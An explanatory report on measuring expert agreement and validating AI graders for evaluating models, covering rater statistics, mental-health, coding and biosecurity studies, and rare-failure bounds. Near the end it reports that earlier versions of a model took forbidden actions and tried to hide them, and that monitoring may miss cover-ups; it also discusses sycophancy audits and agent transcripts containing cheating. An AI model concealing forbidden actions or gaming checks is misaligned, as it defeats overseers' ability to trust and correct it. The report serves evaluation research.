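Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort outputs into categories. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also account for the order of the ratings, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected when ratings are drawn at random from the whole pool. For the two doctors, it is also 0.29. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* recommends alpha whenever the scale is ordered or ratings are missing, and shows that ignoring the order can make raters look considerably less reliable than they are.

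For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = output variance / (output variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Suppose two doctors score answers out of 10, the variance between answers is 4, and the second doctor always gives 2 points less than the first. The variance between raters is then 2 and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Another version of the ICC leaves out the rater variance and gives 1, because the doctors' scores differ by the same amount on every answer. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends comparing the two versions, since a gap between them shows that some raters are systematically stricter than others.

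Researchers must also say whether an ICC describes one rater's ratings or the average of several raters' ratings. If the ICC for one rater is r, the ICC for the average of k raters' ratings is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if the ICC for one rater is 0.40, the ICC for the average of three raters' ratings would be 0.67.

| Ratings | Suitable statistic | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, two experts | Percentage agreement, agreement on failures, Cohen's kappa | Kappa falls when one verdict is rare |
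| Categories or ordered grades, any number of experts, gaps in the data | Krippendorff's alpha | It doesn't separate strict experts from erratic ones |
| Numerical scores, ideally at least 30 outputs and three experts | ICC | It falls when the outputs are all of similar quality |

Like kappa, the ICC depends partly on which outputs the experts rate, so a value of either statistic from one study may not apply to another set of outputs. If the answers in the example had a variance of 1 instead of 4, the same two doctors would have an ICC of 0.33.

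### How well experts agree about AI outputs

Experts can struggle to agree when they judge AI responses about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The pooled ICC was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and about 0.52 for the average of all three. Under a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent. By the formula above, it would take about nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75.

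The three lowest ICCs were for factors related to safety: how clearly the response stated an AI's limits (0.09), how likely it was to cause harm (0.16) and how severe the harm might be (0.19). The highest was for active listening, at 0.30. The low ICCs for harm may be partly because the responses all got similar scores, and don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists disagreed widely. For GPT-5's responses, the psychiatrists' ratings differed from their average by only 0.37 points for severity of harm, compared with 0.92 for stating limits.

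Jafari and colleagues also found that ratings were furthest apart for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for both, and closest for ADHD, at 0.46. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between suicide and ADHD is 0.02 to 0.26 points. This is modest evidence that disagreement varies by topic, especially as it compares one of the topics with the most disagreement, out of ten, with the one with the least.

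*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, reports an even lower figure. It tested whether a package of research instructions helped AI systems plan a search for genetic signs that a lung cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. Two experts rated 21 outputs on a seven-point scale, and the ICC for a single rating was −0.15. The ICC estimates a share of variance, which can't be negative, but the estimate can be when outputs differ little from each other and raters disagree about them. The experts' ratings were only 0.67 points apart on average, so the outputs may have been of roughly equal quality.

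Outputs produced with the package scored 0.39 points higher. Yao and colleagues point out that this is less than the typical gap between the two experts. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the difference is real, because averaging over many outputs can reveal an effect smaller than the gap between raters. The confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.90, is a better guide, and it includes zero. The researchers work for the company whose collection the package came from, which is another reason to wait for a larger study.

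OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of professions. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. Agreement between graders was 70.8%.

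That figure is not corrected for chance. A grader's verdict scores 1 if they prefer the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if they prefer the human, and agreement is one minus the difference between two graders' scores. Two graders choosing at random from the same mix of verdicts would have an agreement of at least 50%, so the chance-corrected figure is at most about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the chance-corrected measures kappa and alpha less suitable because the graders' scores are ordered, but alpha has a version for ordered scores.

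Agreement in GDPval was also highest for the weakest models, partly because their work is easier to tell from a professional's, as Patwardhan and colleagues explain. But chance agreement also rises when graders usually prefer the same side. If graders prefer the human's work 85% of the time, random choices in that proportion would agree 74.5% of the time.

Despite these problems, GDPval's overall scores are far more dependable than a single grader's verdict on one piece of work. Each model's score combines up to nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, so much of the random disagreement averages out.

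### Noise and schools of practice

Averaging ratings works well against noise, meaning slips and passing moods that an expert would not repeat. It works less well when experts apply different standards. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to have each expert rate some outputs twice. Jafari and colleagues did not do this, so they can't determine how much of the disagreement was noise, but they have other evidence that much of it was not.

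Across all factors, Expert A, a psychiatrist, gave a higher score than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. Random errors would go in both directions about equally often. The pattern was strongest for stating an AI's limits, where Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

The reason for the difference emerged in interviews. Expert C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible.

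Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20, which the paper describes as disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even when psychiatrists don't rank the responses in opposite orders. For example, if one psychiatrist always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, alpha is negative because their scores for the same response never match, while two scores drawn at random from the pool match half the time.

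If one expert gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average is 3, which represents neither expert's standard. The average also depends on who sits on the panel. Expert A's average for this factor was 3.82 and Expert C's was 2.13. A panel with two psychiatrists like A and one like C would give an average of 3.26, and a panel with one like A and two like C would give 2.69. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by more than half a point by replacing one psychiatrist, without changing the model.

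Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion between the experts would help, because one of them would have to give up a considered professional view. That seems right for the question of whether an app must remind users that it is an AI, but the rating scale combined that question with several others. Evaluators could ask separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, and psychiatrists would probably agree on both. The health service could then decide whether its app needs the reminder, instead of inferring a policy from an average rating.

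The evidence for distinct schools of practice is still weak. The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't show whether they differed because of their schools or their personalities, and people interviewed after the event may give principled reasons for what were only habits. A stronger design would recruit several experts from each school and check whether they agree more within schools than between them. The harm ratings are also confusing, because the methods section gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but the results section treats a high harm score as meaning more harm. Expert C's high harm scores are therefore weak support for the claim that C saw more danger than the others.

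Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating how well experts agree on each factor before deciding whether to average their ratings. Where agreement is poor, they suggest that experts state their approach before rating and that evaluators report ratings separately for each approach. They would also treat strong disagreement about an output as a reason for closer human review. Averaging hides this disagreement, since scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as scores of 1, 3 and 5.

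### Developers' forecasts against a stopwatch

A few studies have compared experts' judgements with a measured result. The best known is METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and then learned which tasks they could use AI for. Economists and machine-learning experts also forecast the result, and METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

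| Judgement | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers, forecast | 24% less |
| The programmers, looking back | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

All four average judgements are well outside the 95% confidence interval for the measured effect, which runs from 2% to 39% more time. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Many hours of using the tools hardly changed the programmers' minds, and afterwards they believed the task had taken about 80 minutes.

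The same programmers were reasonably good at forecasting how long each task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged the effect of AI, perhaps because they never saw the same task done with and without it. Experts who judge one question well can therefore misjudge a closely related one.

The trial tested tools from early 2025 on large projects that the programmers knew very well, and its result doesn't describe current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten programmers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

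METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true time saving was probably larger. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

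By early 2026 the forecasters may have been right about the direction, but METR's evidence for a larger speed-up comes partly from conversations with participants, the kind of evidence that the first trial had shown to be unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models appear to speed programmers up materially, and that this type of trial no longer works well. Researchers lose their most direct way of checking what experts say about a tool when the experts won't work without it.

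Researchers can still use indirect evidence, but interpreting it again requires judgement. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines for each hour of forecast work, even though the tasks took longer. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

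### Two errors about AI and biology

Experts have also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about solving problems with laboratory experiments. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025.

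The error affected a much more important estimate, the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. Decision-makers who saw only the 0.3% would have had an estimate five times too low by the experts' own reasoning. Nobody can yet check whether either figure is right.

A later study found an error in the other direction. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them.

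Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The last column below divides the success rate with language models by the rate without:

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
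| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately, though the groups were small and the differences between them were uncertain. Knowing how to do laboratory work may make it harder to imagine how a beginner will fail.

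The ranking changes if the evaluator needs to know how much language models help. Because there were so few successes, the trial's ratio of 0.8 has an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all the ratios in the table. When Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' forecasts imply almost the same ratio, though this may be luck.

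In these two biology studies, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A health service could not correct for both errors by assuming that experts are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. It would need a record of how its own experts had done on similar questions.

### What training, examples and adjudication improve

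Rater training usually includes practice on example outputs with agreed scores, followed by a discussion of differences. Industrial psychologists have studied a version of this called frame-of-reference training, used for workplace appraisals, and found that it generally makes ratings more accurate. They measured accuracy as closeness to scores that other experts had agreed on, so the finding is mainly that raters learn a shared standard.

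Evidence from AI evaluation is weaker. The three psychiatrists agreed poorly even after a 90-minute training session with practice ratings. GDPval's professionals had to pass a training course and a quiz, and their agreement was 70.8%. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the training helped, if at all. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can make experts conform to each other, which raises agreement without adding information.

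Feedback has a similar effect on forecasts. After Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the trial's results and each other's predictions, the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 moved into a much narrower range, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It is still unknown whether the new estimates are more accurate.

Adjudication means having a third expert, or a discussion, settle the cases where two experts disagree. It can greatly reduce random errors. If three doctors each judge 96% of answers correctly and their errors are unrelated, the majority verdict is wrong only about 0.5% of the time, compared with 4% for one doctor. In the example with 2 bad answers in 100, the share of fail verdicts that are mistaken would drop from about two-thirds to about a fifth. The third doctor would need to read only the answers on which the first two disagreed, about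 eight in 100.

Those figures hold only if the errors are unrelated. If the first two doctors disagree because one requires a referral in every answer and the other doesn't, the third doctor's view on referrals will settle all eight cases. A reader who sees only the final marks will not know that an adjudicator with the opposite view would have reversed them. Evaluators should keep the original marks and report how many verdicts the adjudicator changed.

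The health service could test its training cheaply. It could randomly choose half of its doctors for a calibration session, then give all of them the same 100 answers, including 20 in which other doctors had planted serious errors. If the trained doctors catch more of the planted errors than the untrained doctors do, without failing more of the sound answers, the session has improved their accuracy. If they only agree with each other more often, the session has made their marking more consistent but not more accurate.

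## Can an AI grader stand in for the expert?

A doctor who takes three minutes to mark an answer needs 500 hours to mark 10,000 answers. GDPval's professionals spent more than an hour on each comparison, so nine comparisons on each of its 220 tasks would take about 2,000 hours for a single model. Many evaluators therefore use an AI grader to mark the answers and have experts build and check the grader.

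Using an AI grader saves money, but its wider coverage may matter more. A random sample of 400 of the health service's conversations would include only about eight emergencies, whereas a grader could read 10,000 and find most of the 200 or so emergencies among them. A grader can also apply one written standard throughout. Where experts hold different standards, as the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did, researchers can write the chosen one into the grader's instructions, where critics can read it and object to it.

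Experts need most help with long transcripts, since the record of one AI agent's work can run to hundreds of pages. Suppose 50 of 5,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a grader flags 150, including 40 of the 50. Experts then read 150 transcripts instead of 5,000, but they still need to know about the ten the grader missed. A random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts would contain, on average, fewer than one of those ten. Evaluators should therefore also plant transcripts with known cheating and count how many the grader flags. Length is a problem for graders too. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites research in which AI graders were unstable on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words.

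### Building a grader and testing it

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues describe how they built graders for AI answers about the news. They work at Forum AI, which is building its evaluations on this method, but they publish enough detail about the method for readers to find its weak points.

They began with the rubric, the written rules for marking. They showed AI-written answers to senior people from fields such as intelligence analysis, journalism and law, and asked them to explain each judgement they made. In-house experts turned these interviews into standards. For example, to judge an answer's sources, a rater sorts them into six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, and notes whether each outlet is state-controlled.

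Then the team tested whether experts apply the rubric alike. It makes sense to do this before working on the grader, because if experts apply the rubric differently, there is no single standard for the grader to match. Two experts who had not helped write the rubric labelled the same items separately, and the team aimed for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Where the raters kept disagreeing, the team revised the wording. A senior expert settled the remaining disagreements to produce a set of agreed labels.

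The team tuned each grader on one part of the labelled set and tested it on another part, the held-out cases. They kept the standards fixed during tuning. Otherwise a team could raise agreement by redefining the categories to suit the grader. The results on the held-out cases were:

| What the rater judges | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Grader against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
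| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Agreement on political lean fell below the team's threshold of 0.67, and they are still revising that part of the rubric. The other results are less certain than they appear because each test used only 100 to 160 items. The 95% confidence intervals include 0.67 for every measure except type of source, so the tests can't reliably show whether the other measures pass.

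For each category, F1 combines the proportion of the grader's labels that match the experts' with the proportion of the experts' labels that the grader also gave. The team's target of 0.70 can be very easy to reach when most answers fall in one category. Suppose doctors pass 94 of 100 answers and a useless grader passes all 100. Its F1 is 0.97 for passes and 0 for failures, and the average weighted by frequency, as in the table, is 0.91. Goldfarb and colleagues also report averages that weight every category equally, which range from 0.73 to 0.95. The useless grader would get 0.48 on that measure. Evaluators would do better to set their target for the equal-weight average, or for F1 on the failures alone.

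They should also compare verdicts item by item, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Epstein had AI graders rule on 378 moves in a wargame, an exercise in which a referee decides whether each player's action succeeds. A panel of four graders changed 40 of the outcomes a fixed rulebook had given, but the total number of successes differed by only 8.

### How much the experts add

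Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build source-quality graders from a short task description and some examples, without expert labels. These graders agreed with the experts on which sources were bad at kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided grader.

The team's conclusion that prompt engineering alone can't replace expert reasoning is too strong for this comparison. The coding agents had one round of revision and had to invent their own scales. Only the guided grader had the experts' categories, which defined what counted as a bad source. A fairer comparison would include a grader given the written rubric but no labels. This would show whether the value of the experts' input lies in the rules or in the labelled examples, which are harder to share.

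Even the guided grader agreed only loosely with the experts about whole answers. Its ranking of answers by the overall quality of their sources had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' ranking. A health service that wants to rank models cannot assume that good agreement on single judgements carries over to the scores built from them.

### Bias, and changes to the grader

A grader can agree well with experts on average and still favour certain models or styles of writing. To check for this, evaluators can have experts mark a random sample of each model's outputs, then compare the grader's errors by model, length and format. If a grader overstates one model's pass rate by 5 percentage points and another's by 1, scores of 80% and 78% become 75% and 77% after correction, which reverses the ranking.

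Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, looked for both kinds of bias in an audit of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The audit was first released in June 2026 and later revised. It covered 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini models. The grader was itself a Gemini model, but it gave its own generation slightly worse scores than the others. Longer responses tended to get higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and more than 0.5 in two of the seven categories of prompt. The grader may be biased against length, or sycophantic responses may tend to be longer. Evaluators could test for length bias by padding some responses with neutral text and grading them again.

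Validation applies to a grader in a specific set-up, which includes the model version, instructions, settings and surrounding software. Keough's software could switch to a different model when the main grader reached its usage limit, and the records don't show which model graded each response. Keough looked for signs of a switch and found none, but nobody can confirm that the same model graded every response.

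A grader's verdicts can also change when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Epstein had two graders, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the same wargame moves twice, six weeks apart. Between 3% and 6% of outcomes changed when the rulebook set the difficulty of a move and the grader could only adjust it, compared with 14% to 16% when the grader set the difficulty itself. The test covered only nine games, and it measured stability but not accuracy, because the game has no right answers. Still, the result is a reason to give graders narrow questions with fixed rules, and to leave any step that needs no judgement to ordinary code, as Goldfarb and colleagues do.

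A sensible routine is to keep a few hundred expert-labelled answers private and run the grader on them after every change. Experts should also label some new answers each time, because newer models may fail in ways the old answers don't include.

### Correcting a grader's scores with an expert sample

Evaluators don't have to discard a biased grader. If experts mark a random sample of the same outputs, the sample shows how far off the grader is, and evaluators can adjust the full set:

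corrected score = grader's score on everything + (experts' score − grader's score) on the sample

Suppose the grader passes 8,000 of 10,000 answers, or 80%. Doctors mark a random 400 of them without seeing the grader's verdicts. On these 400:

| | Doctors pass | Doctors fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 296 | 24 |
| **Grader fails** | 4 | 76 |

The grader passes 320 of the sample (80%) and the doctors pass 300 (75%), so the correction is −5 points and the corrected score is 75%.

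The doctors' marks alone would also have given 75%, but with a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, because only the 28 disagreements add much uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval shrinks from 71–79% to about 72–78%. Without the grader, doctors would have to mark roughly 1,000 answers instead of 400 to get the same precision.

The gain depends on how often the grader and the doctors disagree. If they disagreed on 100 of the 400 answers but the totals stayed the same, the corrected score would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the service would do better to ignore the grader. More elaborate versions of the correction, known as prediction-powered inference, avoid this problem by giving a poor grader less weight.

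The sample must be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. Evaluators can oversample rare, serious cases if they reweight the results afterwards. Keough drew a sample of 1,200 responses that included extra severe ones. After reweighting, the average score was 1.592, compared with 1.597 for the full set.

Keough's comparison with human raters could not support a correction of this kind. The grader's scores were 0.45 points higher than the humans' on a five-point scale, but that figure comes from 73 responses selected because the grader's three votes on them differed widely. Subtracting 0.45 from all 8,830 scores would be justified only if the grader erred by the same amount on responses where its votes were closer together. Keough treats the gap only as a sign that the grader is strict.

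A correction for the average may also be wrong for a subgroup. If all 24 wrongly passed answers were about emergencies, the corrected 75% would be fine for the whole set, but subtracting 5 points from the grader's score on emergencies would leave it far too high.

### Agreeing with a consensus

Keough's grader agreed with the consensus of the human raters at a kappa of 0.78. The humans agreed with each other less, with an average kappa of 0.58 on whether a response was sycophantic and 0.21 on how sycophantic it was. Keough left one pair of raters out of the first average, and including them lowers it to 0.52.

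A grader can agree with the raters' consensus more often than the raters agree with each other without being more accurate than they are, because a consensus cancels out some individual errors. Suppose three raters are each right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors. Any two of them agree on about 75% of cases. Their majority verdict is right 94% of the time, so a grader that is also right 85% of the time agrees with it on 81%. For a fair comparison, evaluators can leave out each rater in turn and compare both that rater and the grader with the consensus of the others.

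The 0.78 is also much less certain than it looks. The human consensus labelled only nine of the 73 responses sycophantic, and the grader missed three of them, so the true miss rate could be from about 12% to 65%. A grader that never called anything sycophantic would have matched the consensus on 88% of responses, compared with 96% for the real one. The raters were not independent either, since Keough was one of the five and three others were relatives.

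Most of the audit's findings depend on the severity scores, where the evidence is weakest. The correlation between the grader's scores and the humans' average was 0.23. The humans also seem to have understood the task differently from the grader. When they thought a response gave in to the user's request, they usually called it sycophantic as well (a correlation of 0.71), while the grader treated the two as almost unrelated on the same responses (0.07). Three other AI models that used Keough's rubric also separated the two more than the humans did. The AI graders may have followed the rubric more carefully than the people, or they may share an idea of sycophancy that people don't hold. Keough leaves this open, but trained, independent raters could help to settle it.

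### A grader that agrees with itself

Some validations involve no experts at all. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, tested an instrument in which an AI model scores responses on nine dimensions, such as memory integration and hallucination control, with six questions for each. They relied heavily on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a group of questions rise and fall together. (It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.)

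In an early check, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.008 to 0.903 across the nine dimensions. The researchers later blamed malformed data for the two values near zero, which rose to just over 0.5 once they fixed the format. After several rounds of rewriting questions, alpha was between 0.770 and 0.922 for all nine dimensions.

That is an improvement in consistency, but the same model answers all six questions about a response. If one overall judgement of the response influences every answer, alpha will be high whatever that judgement is based on. In the instrument's early check, for example, the questions on tool use had a respectable alpha of 0.758, even though the grader was marking responses down for not using tools in a condition where the researchers had deliberately provided none. The team found the fault by comparing scores between conditions and reading the grader's explanations. Their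 validation plan includes no comparison with human experts, so it can't show whether an expert would give similar scores.

### Judging research proposals

Grading is hardest where experts are unsure what good work looks like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. If they can, more of that research might be automated. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each group of proposals went to four researchers, who scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

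Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only cases where the confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and the confident researcher's preference served as the correct answer for each. They estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time.

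The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the others scored as low as 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

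Errors in the labels lower every grader's score. If the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. A grader that always picked the better proposal would then score 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it is right about 64% of the time, still far below the researchers' 87%.

The labels also record which proposals researchers preferred before anyone had carried out the research. The test keeps only clear cases, so a high score would not show that a model can judge close ones, where the researchers hardly agreed.

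### When everyone makes the same mistake

Agreement with experts, the usual argument for an AI grader's validity, is good evidence only to the extent that the experts are right. Suppose the doctors who label the answers all follow outdated guidance, which makes 5% of their labels wrong. A grader that copies their labels perfectly would get 100% agreement and one that is always right would get 95%, so an evaluator choosing by agreement would pick the less accurate grader.

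Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, makes the same point about tests that use simulated customers. If the simulation is unrealistic, raters can agree perfectly about conversations that no real customer would have. Caban also found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

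Adding more AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, any two agree on 82% of cases and the majority is wrong on 2.8%. Now suppose they share most of their errors, and all three are wrong together on 8% of cases. Pairwise agreement rises to 96%, but the majority is wrong on about 8%. An evaluator who measured quality by agreement would choose the second panel, even though its majority is wrong more often.

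Taking three votes from the same model offers the least protection against noise in the scores. Keough compared four AI graders from three developers and found that about half of the noise in their scores came from differences between the graders. Repeated votes from one grader can't reduce that part of the noise.

Epstein describes a case of shared error from a separate benchmark on Australian clinical policy. Eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI model checking the answer key accepted that answer even though the primary source contradicted it. Epstein presents this single anecdote as an illustration rather than an experiment, but it shows how the reasonable shortcut of treating agreement between strong models as a sign that the key is wrong can introduce errors into a correct key.

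Disagreement or stated uncertainty within a panel may not give much warning either. In Epstein's wargame, the four graders' estimates were no further apart on moves where the panel overturned the rulebook than on other moves. The graders could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Finding shared errors requires evidence that the panel did not produce, such as an official guideline, a planted mistake or the patient's later outcome. The health service could have someone check a sample of the doctors' labels against current guidance, including labels on which every doctor and grader agreed. Without outside evidence, the service's corrected score of 75% supports only the claim that its doctors would accept about three-quarters of the answers.

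## When does expert judgement take the place of statistical checks?

The health service can put a margin of error on its corrected 75% because it has many answers of the same kind, the answers vary in quality, and its doctors can mark them. If any of these conditions fails, a better formula won't help, and somebody has to make a judgement.

One reason is that models saturate the tests. On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, they went from low single-digit scores to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic gave it, on all ten trials of each. This shows that the model has at least the skill needed for the hardest challenge, but not how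 much more it has.

Error bars widen even before a test is fully saturated. METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test had few tasks that long, so it could hardly distinguish a model at one end of that range from one at the other.

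When experts disagree about what a good answer is, collecting more ratings measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it. The psychiatrists who rated 360 responses disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, and rating 36,000 would not have brought them closer to agreement.

Other questions are about an event that will happen at most once. A board deciding whether to release a model can't sample from a large set of similar releases. If a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 1% and no disaster follows, the true risk could easily have been 10%.

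People may also care about an ability, such as good taste in choosing research problems, before anyone has built a test for it. And some harms are too rare to appear in any sample that is practical to collect.

### Failures too rare to count

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

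(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Conversations with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A doctor who spends three minutes on each conversation would need 150,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work, to read three million of them. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the service would need 4.7 million conversations to support the same claim.

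An AI grader could read that many conversations, but if it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of conversations gives a bound on its rate. The formula also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but people trying to get a dangerous answer choose their questions deliberately.

Anthropic reports a rate of this kind for Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of the model occasionally took a forbidden action and then tried to hide it. Automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It found none for the final version. Successful cover-ups are the hardest to catch, and if the monitoring catches only one cover-up in ten, the true rate is ten times the observed rate. Anthropic says the rate may also be higher in other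 kinds of use.

Evaluators can sometimes replace one impossible test with two feasible ones. Suppose a dangerous answer reaches a patient only if the model writes it and a separate filter fails to stop it. If the model writes no dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations, and the filter stops all 3,000 dangerous answers planted to test it, each failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. The product of these two bounds is one in a million.

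The multiplication works only if the filter stops the model's real mistakes as reliably as it stops planted ones. Someone who understands both systems has to judge whether it does, because testing this directly would require a large collection of real dangerous answers. The calculation therefore still needs expert judgement, but on a much narrower question.

The calculation also assumes that the filter is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in August. Testing the filter more thoroughly would not have revealed the gap.

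### The research threshold for Claude Mythos Preview

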